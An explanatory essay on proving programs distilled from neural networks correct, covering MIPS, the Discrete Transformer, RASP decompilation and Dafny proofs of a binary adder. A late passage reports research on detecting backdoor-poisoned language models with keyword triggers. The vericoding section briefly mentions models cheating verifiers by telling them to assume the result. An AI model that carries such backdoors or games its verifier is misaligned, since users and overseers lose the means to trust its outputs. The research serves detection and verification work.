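# Does proving a distilled program correct make the trained model safe?

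## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Formal verification means proving, in a form a machine can check, that software meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Engineers use it on chip designs and, with a great deal of labour, have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. It is hard to apply to neural networks because a network is a large collection of numbers, adjusted in training until the outputs come out right, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. One proposal is to let a network learn a task, rewrite what it learned as ordinary code, and prove things about the code instead.

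*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the proposal as part of a larger plan for keeping advanced AI under human control. It traces the idea to a 2018 talk by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and a 2013 paper by Steve Omohundro. The argument starts from the advantage that neural networks have in training. A network's error changes smoothly as its internal numbers change, so a training procedure can repeatedly work out which small adjustment to each number would reduce the error, and make it. The space of Python programs isn't smooth in this way, so anyone searching it has to pick through exponentially many separate candidates. Once training is over, the network no longer needs this advantage, and running it is only one way of doing a lot of arithmetic in parallel. Ordinary software can do that too, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They therefore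 propose using a network to learn and ordinary code to run what it has learned.

That leaves four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, producing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. Machine learning already beats people at discovery for many tasks, including translation. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI help, and leave the code and the proof to AI systems. A language model could write the code directly, or another AI system with full access to the trained network could work out what the network computes and write that down. The second approach would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Either way, the result is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George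 Necula's 1998 thesis. The plan also includes hardware that won't run anything without such a proof, which raises separate disputes about what anyone can prove about physical devices.

Nobody would have to understand the proofs, because checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one means searching an enormous space. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes about 300 lines of Python. Under their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) urged his audience not to deploy the most powerful networks at all, and to extract verified software from them instead.

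### Networks, programs, specifications and proofs

A trained network, N, is a neural network whose behaviour comes from data. It takes an input x and gives an output N(x). A distilled program, P, is ordinary code meant to reproduce what N computes. The program's fidelity is the extent to which its outputs match N's.

The standard small example is binary addition. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a memory between steps, to add two binary numbers. Their extraction method then turned the network into about a dozen lines of Python. The code works through the columns from right to left. In each column, it writes a 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two of the three are.

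A specification, S, is a formal statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "a representation of the intent in a formal language". A specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the proof covers, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. For the adder, the precondition might be that both lists have the same length and contain only 0s and 1s, and the postcondition that the output, read as a binary number, is the sum. *AlgoVeri* (2026), another benchmark for verified code, describes the specification as a contract and separates it from the implementation and the proof. The separation matters because someone can get any one of the three right and another wrong.

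Intent, I, is what the people concerned want the system to do and not do, whether or not anyone has written it down. For addition, we can treat I as a set of acceptable input-output pairs, like S. For a system that lands aeroplanes, people care about what happens after the output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that proofs about outcomes need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. The argument below uses only input-output pairs, but a pair may be unacceptable because of what it leads to.

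Testing runs the program on some inputs and checks the results. McCarthy (1985) criticized it as a way of establishing correctness, writing in *Proving programs correct* that it "is like verifying a mathematical theorem by substituting numbers". For example, an adder that takes two ten-digit binary numbers has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible input pairs. Michaud and colleagues tested each candidate network on a batch of 65,536 examples, which can cover at most a sixteenth of them. Testing all million pairs is feasible, but 64-digit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, which is too many to test.

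A proof avoids checking every pair of numbers by reasoning about one column in general. Suppose that after some number of columns, the digits written so far, together with the outstanding carry, equal the sum of the columns read so far. This is true before the first column, when everything is zero. The next column has two digits, which together with the carry make three bits, so there are eight possible cases. In each case, the digit written plus twice the new carry equals the total of the three bits, so the statement remains true after that column, and therefore after any number of columns. Michaud and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of this kind in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It covers any binary numbers, including those outside the test set.

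The difference also shows up in practice. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) had already used much the same method, with decision trees instead of Python. They trained a deep network to play a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen, and distilled the network into a tree of yes-or-no questions. The tree got a perfect score in play, but a solver found a starting position from which it would lose. Positions and speeds in the game are real numbers, so playing it could never test them all. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree. Their proof that the tree never loses applies to this modified game, with known physics and a ball whose vertical speed never drops below a set minimum.

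### The argument in symbols

Let X be the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition. What the proof establishes is

for every x in X, (x, P(x)) is in S.

This is a statement about a mathematical object, the program P. What people want is a statement about a machine in use. Write R for whatever system they actually switch on, and R(x, c) for its output when it receives x under conditions c, where conditions means the compiler, the processor, the other software on the machine and so on. Let U be the set of all pairs (x, c) that the system meets in use. Then the statement people want is

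for every (x, c) in U, (x, R(x, c)) is in I.

Getting from one to the other takes three further premises. Let C be the set of conditions that the proof assumed.

- Agreement: for every x in X and every c in C, R(x, c) = P(x). The system that runs gives the same output as the program.
- Specification: for every x in X, if (x, y) is in S then (x, y) is in I. The specification allows nothing that the intent forbids.
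- Coverage: for every (x, c) in U, x is in X and c is in C. Real inputs and conditions fall within those the proof assumed.

The conclusion follows in four steps. Let (x, c) be any pair that occurs in use. By coverage, x is in X and c is in C. The proof then shows that (x, P(x)) is in S. By agreement, R(x, c) equals P(x), so (x, R(x, c)) is also in S. By the specification premise, that pair is in I.

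Remove any one premise and the adder supplies a counterexample.

- Without agreement: N is the system that runs, and it matches P on every pair of numbers except one, where it returns all zeros.
- Without the specification premise: S asks only for the sum modulo 1,024, a ten-column adder with no place for a final carry meets it, and someone who wanted ordinary addition gets 0 for 1,023 + 1.
- Without coverage: a damaged file puts a 2 in one of the lists, and the code copies the 2 into what should be a binary number.

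If a premise is false, the proof no longer supports the claim that the system is safe, though the system may be safe for other reasons. The premises are also a little stronger than the conclusion needs, because R could differ from P and still give an acceptable output, and S could allow bad outputs that P happens not to produce.

One of these failures is the specification gap, the difference between what S allows and what people intended. Another is the deployment gap, the difference between the code and conditions that the proof assumed and the system that runs. Both the proof and the run depend on the trusted base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved correct. It usually includes the compiler and the hardware. It also includes the verifier, since a bug in the verifier could make it accept a false proof.

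It is easy to simplify the proof in ways that make the premises less likely to hold. Shrinking X leaves less to prove, but more real inputs then fall outside it. Loosening S also makes the proof easier, but the specification premise becomes harder to believe. In the extreme case, the postcondition is simply "true", which every program meets. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for this substitution in specifications that language models had translated from one verification language to another. So knowing that someone has verified a program tells us very little unless we also know X and S.

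A real accident can be harder to assign to one premise than the adder suggests. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes how, on 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argues that proving the program correct beforehand would not have helped. If the precondition had ruled out echoes from the moon, the coverage premise would have failed, and the repair would be to guard the inputs. If nobody had thought to rule them out, and S required an alarm on any echo of that strength, then the moonrise was a valid input for which S required an output that no one wanted, and the repair would be to rewrite the specification.

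Most of this was familiar decades before Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, listed what could still go wrong with a verified program: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler may be wrong, the verifier may be faulty, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. The last item is the specification gap, and the others concern the trusted base. A distilled program may also fail to match the trained model it imitates. McCarthy's list has no such item because the programs he had in mind did not imitate anything.

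### Safe program or safe network

"We proved it safe" can mean two things. The first is that the distilled program is safe to run. Then R is P itself, compiled and executed, and agreement holds as long as the trusted base works correctly. The safety argument doesn't depend on N, so the proof would be just as good if a person had written P from scratch, and P may meet S on every input even if it imitates N badly. Low fidelity might make P useless at the task if S does not fully specify the task, but the proof would still hold. Tegmark and Omohundro make this claim. They also say, and call it controversial, that the powerful systems people deploy under their plan will generally not be neural networks. Bastani and colleagues likewise verified the tree. Their solver found a position from which the tree loses, but this doesn't show whether the original network would have lost from there.

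The other meaning is that the original network is safe to run. In this case R is N, and agreement requires that N(x) = P(x) for every x in X, or at least that N's output stays within S wherever the two differ. The proof about P establishes neither condition. If we know only that N and P disagree on a fraction ε of inputs from some distribution, we can conclude that N breaks the specification on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. This bound may be useful, but it is a statistical claim about typical inputs, which is the kind of claim the proof was supposed to replace.

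The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because "algorithm" can refer to either the program or what the network does. In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented the adder as a black box containing an unknown algorithm, then showed Python code that implements the algorithm, then a proof "that this algorithm actually correctly adds up all numbers". The Dafny proof is enough to support that claim if "this algorithm" means the Python code, but if it means whatever the network does, the claim also depends on the agreement premise.

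The network can also run without having to match any program if a runtime checker tests each proposed output against S before it takes effect and blocks the ones that fail. R is then the network and the checker together, and the proof has to be about the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such guarantees on an AI system's outputs even when the system itself remains uninterpretable.

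## Turning a trained network into a program

The argument so far assumes we already have the program P, but someone first has to extract it from the network N, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) look nothing like code. The Python adder came from MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that Michaud and colleagues designed to run without human help. Several of its steps change the network slightly or pick one program out of many that fit, and each of those steps can make P behave differently from N.

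### How MIPS works

MIPS starts from a recurrent network, which keeps its memory in a list of numbers known as the hidden state, h. At step i, the network updates h with the next input, x(i):

h(i) = f(h(i − 1), x(i))

y(i) = g(h(i))

Here y(i) is the output, and f and g are small neural networks. MIPS has to find a formula for each. It then pastes the formulas into a template, a Python loop that runs for ten or twenty steps because the benchmark's lists have that many items.

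A small network should be easier to read, so MIPS looks for the smallest one that does the task. Five whole numbers fix the architecture: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. That allows about 75 million architectures, which MIPS ranks roughly from simple to complex. It moves up the ranking in jumps, training five networks with different random starting weights at each stop, until one of them gets everything right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. Then it searches backwards for a simpler architecture that also works. Passing one batch isn't a very strict test, because a network that fails on one example in 100,000 would do so about half the time.

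The weights of the winning network still look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. If f is linear, then h(i) = W h(i − 1) + V x(i) + b for some matrices W and V and a list of numbers b. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace h by Ah, W by AWA⁻¹, V by AV and b by Ab, and have g multiply by A⁻¹ first, without changing any output, apart from numerical error. MIPS uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which W and V contain as many zeros and ones as possible.

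The next two steps do alter it. In one, MIPS removes the part of b that lies in directions along which W multiplies lengths by less than 0.1, and adjusts g to compensate. The compensation is exact only if that factor is zero. The other rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. Michaud and colleagues take a near-integer weight as a sign that training was approaching a discrete operation but didn't quite reach it.

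They may well be right about that, but rounding can still change the answers. Imagine a network that keeps a running total by multiplying the old total by 0.995 and adding the next number. After ten 1s its total is 9.78, which rounds to the correct answer, 10. After twenty 1s it is 19.08, which rounds to 19 instead of 20. MIPS would turn the 0.995 into 1, and the resulting program would add correctly however long the sequence, so it would compute a different function from the network.

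MIPS then feeds the training data through the network and records the hidden states. For binary addition, each state is a pair of numbers, and when plotted, the 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters. The four clusters encode two bits, the digit just written and the carry. If only the cluster matters, the network is a finite state machine, with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state and the output in every case. This is another approximation, because it ignores the scatter within each cluster. The data doesn't show which bits each cluster stands for, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. The number of assignments grows quickly, from 24 for four clusters to 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

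Some networks store integers instead of bits. Their hidden states form a regular grid that training has stretched, tilted and shifted, and MIPS has to work out which integers each point stands for. In one dimension, for example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all separated by multiples of 1.5, so each is 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS finds the spacing with a version of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors, which it extends to higher dimensions by comparing volumes. Real hidden states are noisy, so the algorithm stops when a remainder is close enough to zero. MIPS tries many cut-offs and keeps the grid with the shortest description.

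At this point f and g are lookup tables over bits or integers, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits each table. For bits, it can always write a formula that lists the cases that give a 1, but it looks for a shorter one, such as a condition on how many of the inputs are 1. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If the function isn't linear, it goes through formulas of up to six symbols and accepts one that agrees with 100 data points. When it finds none, it inserts a placeholder, and the resulting program is wrong.

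The programs don't always look like something a person would write. The program for bitwise OR, which gives a 1 if either of two bits is 1, tests whether their sum exceeds 0. The program for bitwise AND uses a six-clause formula that refers to bits left over from the previous position, even though the output never depends on them. The program is correct, but a reader has to work through the cases to see that.

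### What MIPS could and couldn't extract

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the extracted program performed it with 100% accuracy. They therefore compared the program directly with the right answers and only indirectly with the network, which had also reached 100% accuracy on a test batch. That is the more useful comparison for someone who plans to run the program, but it doesn't show someone who plans to run the network whether the two agree on inputs outside the test data.

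MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, solved 30. Thirteen tasks were solved only by MIPS, eleven only by GPT-4 Turbo, and nineteen by neither. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is now out of date. It was also unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo had to guess each rule from a pair of ten-item lists, with three attempts, while MIPS had a network trained on millions of examples. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether their method could solve any tasks that a language model couldn't, and it solved thirteen that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

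Michaud and colleagues kept only the 62 tasks that the recurrent networks had learned with 100% accuracy, so MIPS failed to extract programs from about half of the perfectly trained networks. Some of these look no harder than the ones on which it succeeded. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4. It also failed on the network that outputs the largest number seen so far, even though that network's hidden state is a single number.

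Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways the method fails. Sometimes the hidden states are nearly discrete, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person could often guess the formula despite the errors, but the regression needs a perfect table. In other cases the network isn't a finite state machine. The networks that report the most frequent digit so far carry information in continuous quantities, so there are no clusters to find. More careful engineering might fix the noise, but continuous computation violates the method's assumption that the network is a finite state machine.

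### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which process all the positions in a text together. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a small feedforward network, which transforms the information at each position. The heads and feedforward networks all add their results to one shared list of numbers per position. Many features overlap in the same numbers, so it is hard to tell what any one number stands for.

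One response is to build a transformer in which the components' results can't overlap. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* so that every component appends its result to a list as a separate entry. An attention head can only copy a value from some position, and each arithmetic unit reads just two entries. Early in training, a component can read a blend of many entries, but gradually lowering a setting called temperature from 10 to 0.1 forces it to settle on particular ones.

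After that, Zhang and colleagues can examine the parts one at a time. They check whether each attention head always looks back a fixed number of positions, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Heads that did neither had no effect on the answer. They use symbolic regression to find a formula for each arithmetic unit, and build the program by tracing back from the output, leaving out entries with very small weights.

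On the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of the extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 21 for MIPS. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, such as detecting palindromes. Binary addition was one of the four that fell short, at 0.99, and a program that gets some additions wrong cannot be proved to add correctly. The gain over MIPS came from five further tasks with continuous values, including a falling object and a damped oscillator. The programs for these tasks were close but not exact, with typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009.

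The raw code also needs simplifying before anyone can read it. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, it multiplies and adds constants such as 3.57, −0.41 and −0.56. Simplification turns this into x + x′ − 2xx′, where x and x′ are the two bits, and this formula is exactly correct. Anyone who then writes a proof has to state which version it covers, and run that version.

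The Discrete Transformer can't explain a network already trained in the usual way. This matters less if the plan is to run P and discard N, because then the network only has to learn the task in a way that lets us extract its algorithm afterwards. However, the Discrete Transformer is limited in what it can learn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

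*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) adapts the programming language to the transformer instead of changing the transformer. RASP is a family of languages whose basic operations correspond to what transformers do, such as selecting positions and averaging over them. The paper defines a dialect into which a GPT-2-type transformer translates exactly if the factor it repeatedly uses to rescale its numbers is fixed. That factor normally depends on the input, but in networks that still work with a fixed one, the program and the network give the same outputs.

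The resulting program can be very long. An attention head may respond to the symbol at a position, to the position itself, or to any pairing of these between two positions, and each possibility takes a line of code. Later layers build on every combination from the earlier ones, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became 56 lines of code and a four-layer network became 16,201,616.

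Nearly all of those lines are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues prune the program by switching parts off, keeping the ones that affect the output, and replacing what they can with standard operations from a library. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common one. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols is nearly as short. It labels each position with the symbol before it, finds the position whose label matches the symbol it has just written, and writes the symbol at that position.

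A pruned program may no longer match the network exactly, so Huang and colleagues measure how often the two agree. Their match accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. This measure is strict, since one disagreement makes the whole input a mismatch, but the threshold for passing is more lenient. They call a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. Of the programs that pass, they keep the shortest, even if a longer one matches better. That is reasonable for studying how transformers compute, but it lets the program differ from the network on up to one test input in ten.

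Huang and colleagues could decompile only networks that had learned to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the networks handled the longer inputs, and for none of the three on which they didn't. The pattern was weaker for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Decompilation worked for nine of the fourteen networks that handled longer strings and none of the three that didn't.

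Huang and colleagues see the failures as evidence about the networks, since a network that has learned a patchwork of rules of thumb contains no short program to extract. This seems right, but it's a problem for anyone hoping to make networks safe by extraction, because the networks that most need checking may be the ones that have learned a patchwork.

### Language models that read weights

In November 2026 the best match between a network and its program came from asking a language model to read the network's weights. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without running any code. The network plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to break bricks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated and extended this work over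 three days at the Alan Turing Institute. One of their additions was to have a language model turn a network's weights into a program.

Two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each tried to write a Python program equivalent to Astra's Breakout network. Both had the network's weights and architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and each averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

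The two models also gave the same account of how the network plays. Two units in the first layer detect the ball's direction, another four compute the column where it will come down, and the second layer steers the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Both models could reproduce its outputs even when Goworek and colleagues gave them no information about the game. The method also worked on networks that played badly. Programs decompiled from three other networks, one of which averaged a single point, matched those networks in every state tested, including their mistakes.

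However, none of these networks had learned anything from data. A language model had written the weights of each one, apparently by first working out a strategy and then translating it into numbers. The weights of Astra's network suggest this, since about 96% of the 20,486 are zero and many of the others are so large that its units act as on/off switches. In a network trained on the game in the usual way, nearly all the weights are non-zero and half are smaller than about 0.08. So the two models were recovering a program that another model had written into the weights. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work and earlier attempts to recover RASP programs from transformers that a compiler had built from RASP programs.

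That makes the perfect match weak evidence about trained networks, because nobody wrote a program into them and they may not contain a short one. Even a written network can be harder to translate exactly than Astra's. Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, with smaller weights, and its exact translation into rules holds only for boards that can occur in a real game. On impossible boards, its units can take values between on and off. A proof that relied on the translation would need a precondition excluding those boards.

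Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on networks trained in the usual way, including networks for three games they had chosen or designed. They asked Astra to work out what game each network played from its weights alone. Astra was good at locating things on the board. For Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in every run. But it said the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the action that normally does nothing. In another game, Astra described the hazards but missed that an enemy ship fires them.

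Even a person can see much of the layout in the first layer. Training changes the weights attached to a square only if something appears there, so a plot of their sizes roughly maps where objects have been. The plot doesn't show the rules of the game in the same way. The two experiments differ in where the weights came from, and also in that the models that wrote Python could run calculations on the weights, while Astra in this test could not. Goworek and colleagues didn't ask for code from a trained network under the same conditions as before, which would have been a cleaner comparison. They describe their results as preliminary, and language models from the families under test wrote most of the experimental code.

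Another of their tests suggests that success depends heavily on the task. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short set of rules. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%. Writing weights differs from extracting a program, but the result fits the suspicion that some of what networks learn can't be written as a compact program.

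### How far this is from a general language model

All the successful extractions involved small networks doing one well-defined task. In the networks that MIPS solved, the hidden state never held more than seven numbers. The main experiments with the Discrete Transformer used one or two layers, each with two or three attention heads. Huang and colleagues used ordinary transformers with up to four layers and up to 256 numbers at each position. A language model with 190 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, has over 9,000 times as many weights as the Breakout network.

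MIPS failed on a one-number memory, so size isn't the only obstacle. A language model's training text draws on grammar, facts about the world and many separate skills. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express all of it, and they did not attempt one. They think a language model might still contain small programs for particular jobs. Earlier researchers found some evidence for this in attention heads that continue a repeated sequence in much the same way as the extracted copying program. A proof about such a program would cover only its job, not the rest of the model.

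Goworek and colleagues studied models closer to a general language model, though they were trying to detect tampering, not extract a program. They trained pairs of 190-million-weight language models, one clean and one poisoned so that a secret keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra had to identify the poisoned model from the weights, without running any code. It succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training. When the poisoning happened only at the end, it succeeded in seven of ten, too few to rule out luck.

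In the first case, Astra had detected that some rare symbols showed traces of training in only one of the two models. It identified them as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. It did not find the keyword in any run. Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on small add-on sets of weights for a language model with 800 million weights. Astra identified the malicious set in 23 of 32 pairs when that set made the model lie or run scams all the time, but did no better than chance when a keyword triggered the bad behaviour. It could not determine what the malicious weights made the model do in either case.

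## Proving the program correct on every input

Michaud and colleagues formally verified one of the 32 programs that MIPS extracted correctly, the binary adder. With clearer variable names, the Python is:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        digits.append(digit)
    return digits
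```

The lists s and t hold the two numbers, starting with the ones column. The symbol ^ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ, so using it twice gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The next line works out the new carry. Here is how the program adds 6 and 7:

| Column | Digit of 6 | Digit of 7 | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
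| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other six columns contain only zeros. The answer has a 1 in the ones, fours and eights columns, so it is 13.

### What the specification requires

Michaud and colleagues converted this program to Dafny and added a specification. Its precondition requires both inputs to have exactly ten digits. The Dafny version stores each digit as true or false, so the precondition doesn't have to rule out digits other than 0 and 1. That leaves 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible pairs of inputs.

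The postcondition has three parts:

- The output has ten digits.
- Each digit follows a carry rule, which gives the digit in terms of its own column and the previous one.
- The whole output equals the result of Dafny's built-in addition for ten-bit numbers.

The carry rule is nearly a copy of the program. It computes each digit with the same formula, but the output doesn't include the carries, so the rule has to reconstruct each one from the previous column. That column produced a carry if both of its input digits were 1, or if exactly one was 1 and the program wrote a 0 there.

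If the carry rule were the only requirement on the digits, the specification would be circular, because the proof would show only that the program follows its own rule. If MIPS had extracted a faulty adder that carries a 1 whenever either input digit is 1, someone could copy that rule into the postcondition and Dafny would accept the proof, even though the program would compute 1 + 0 as 3.

Comparing the program with Dafny's own addition prevents this, because that definition doesn't come from the program. The definition packs each input into a ten-bit number, adds the two numbers and unpacks the result. The faulty adder would fail the comparison at 1 + 0.

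However, ten-bit addition is addition modulo 1,024, as in the earlier specification where 1023 + 1 equals 0. The program also gives 0, because it discards the carry from the tenth column. Just under half of the possible input pairs (523,776) have a true sum of 1,024 or more, and for these the proof guarantees an output that is 1,024 too low.

This isn't necessarily a bug. Processors also do arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, and the network had only ten steps in which to write digits. The program still gives ordinary sums when both numbers are below 512. Michaud and colleagues accurately say in their appendix that the proof shows equivalence to ten-bit addition. But in the main text they claim that the program "correctly adds *any* binary numbers", which is false for longer numbers and, if "adds" has its ordinary meaning, for nearly half of the pairs of ten-digit numbers.

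Bursuc and colleagues include a specification for binary addition that has neither limitation. It allows lists of any length. It defines the value of a list as its first digit plus twice the value of the rest, and requires the value of the output to equal the sum of the values of the inputs. The MIPS adder doesn't meet this specification, because its output for 1,023 + 1 has the value 0 instead of 1,024. The specification also doesn't use columns or carries, so it can't contain the same mistake about them as a program.

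Other specifications in the same benchmark do repeat an algorithm. One task is to count the multiples of k between a and b. Its specification gives a formula for the answer rather than defining it as the number of multiples. The formula divides b and a − 1 by k, rounds both results down and subtracts the second from the first. This method is valid, but the specification implements the rounding incorrectly. Dafny's division already rounds down when k is positive, yet the specification's rounding function adjusts negative numbers as if division rounded towards zero. When k = 2, a = −1 and b = 0, the specification therefore requires the answer 2, so a program that correctly counted 0 as the only even number in the range would fail verification.

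### How Dafny covers a million cases without running them

Dafny proves the adder correct without running it. It turns the program and its specification into logical statements called verification conditions, in which the input digits are unknowns. It passes these to an automatic solver, which tries to show that no values of the unknowns make any statement false. If the solver succeeds, the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the precondition.

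For each loop, someone has to give the solver a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Dafny then has to prove that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*).

The MIPS program for running totals gives a simple example. It sets a variable a to 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 − a. The invariant is that a equals 884 minus the total so far. This is true at the start, when the total is 0. Subtracting the next number from a keeps it true, because the total grows by the same amount. The output is therefore always the total. A person writing the program wouldn't have included the 884, which isn't needed to add up numbers. Extracted programs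 often contain numbers like this, so whoever writes the invariant has to work out first what the variables stand for.

For the adder, Michaud and colleagues used the carry rule as the invariant, which means that at the start of each pass through the loop, the current carry and all the digits written so far must follow the rule. Before the first column, no digits have been written and the carry is 0, so the invariant holds. The solver needs to check only the eight cases described earlier to show that each pass preserves it. After ten passes, all ten digits therefore follow the rule.

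The solver still has to show that digits which follow the carry rule are the digits of the ten-bit sum. The Dafny code contains no intermediate steps, so the solver has to do this by itself, which is manageable with only 20 unknown bits. The carry rule is therefore useful in the proof, even though it would be worthless as the whole specification. A proof for numbers of any length couldn't rely on a ten-bit type and would need an invariant about the total, like the one in the earlier column-by-column argument.

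### What was proved and what was not

The theorem is that for any two arrays of ten true-or-false values, the Dafny program finishes and returns the last ten binary digits of their sum. The proof doesn't establish any of the following:

- *That the program gives the ordinary sum when it is 1,024 or more.* It doesn't.
- *That the program works for numbers of other lengths.* The Python ignores every digit after the tenth and stops with an error if a list is too short.
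- *That the Python is correct.* The proof is about the Dafny version, and nobody proved that the two versions agree.
- *That the trained network adds correctly.* This depends on how closely the network matches the program.
- *That a computer running the program will give the right answer.* This also depends on the compiler and the hardware.

The Dafny version of the program uses true and false instead of 1 and 0, and fills in an array instead of adding items to a list. Anyone who reads both versions will probably conclude that they give the same answers for lists of ten bits. But this is a person's judgement, and it would be much harder to make for longer programs.

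For this program, testing could have done as well as the proof. Running the Python on every pair of numbers and comparing each answer with the sum modulo 1,024 would cover every input in the theorem, and it would check the Python without converting it first. The adder demonstrates well how such a proof works, but a proof only becomes necessary for much longer numbers.

### How much of the work AI can do

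Michaud and colleagues manually turned about a dozen lines of Python into a 113-line Dafny file, and said that this work should ideally be automatic. Language models have since become much better at it.

Bursuc and colleagues ran the largest test, in September 2025. In the task, which they call vericoding, a model receives a formal specification, along with any definitions it relies on, and has to write both the code and the proof. For most tasks, the model gets five attempts and sees the verifier's error messages after each failure. The researchers blocked known ways of cheating, such as commands that tell the verifier to assume what the model should prove. Most tasks involve a single function, and the solutions are typically shorter than 100 lines.

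They tested nine models in three languages. Besides Dafny, they used Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and Lean, in which the user normally builds a proof step by step.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Part of the difference comes from how much work a proof takes in each language. Dafny's ordinary integers have no size limit. Verus works with the fixed-size integers that Rust programs use, so a proof also has to deal with overflow, as when the ten-bit adder loses its last carry. Lean leaves more of the proof to the model, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. The tasks also varied between languages, but *AlgoVeri* used matching specifications in all three and likewise found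 Dafny the most promising for language models.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a proof that automatic solvers cannot complete alone. The program checks whether a number is not prime by trying possible divisors up to its square root. Verifying it produces 15 conditions to prove, and automatic solvers prove 14 of them. The last is the mathematical fact that a number with no divisor between 2 and its square root is prime, which a person or an AI system has to prove separately in Lean.

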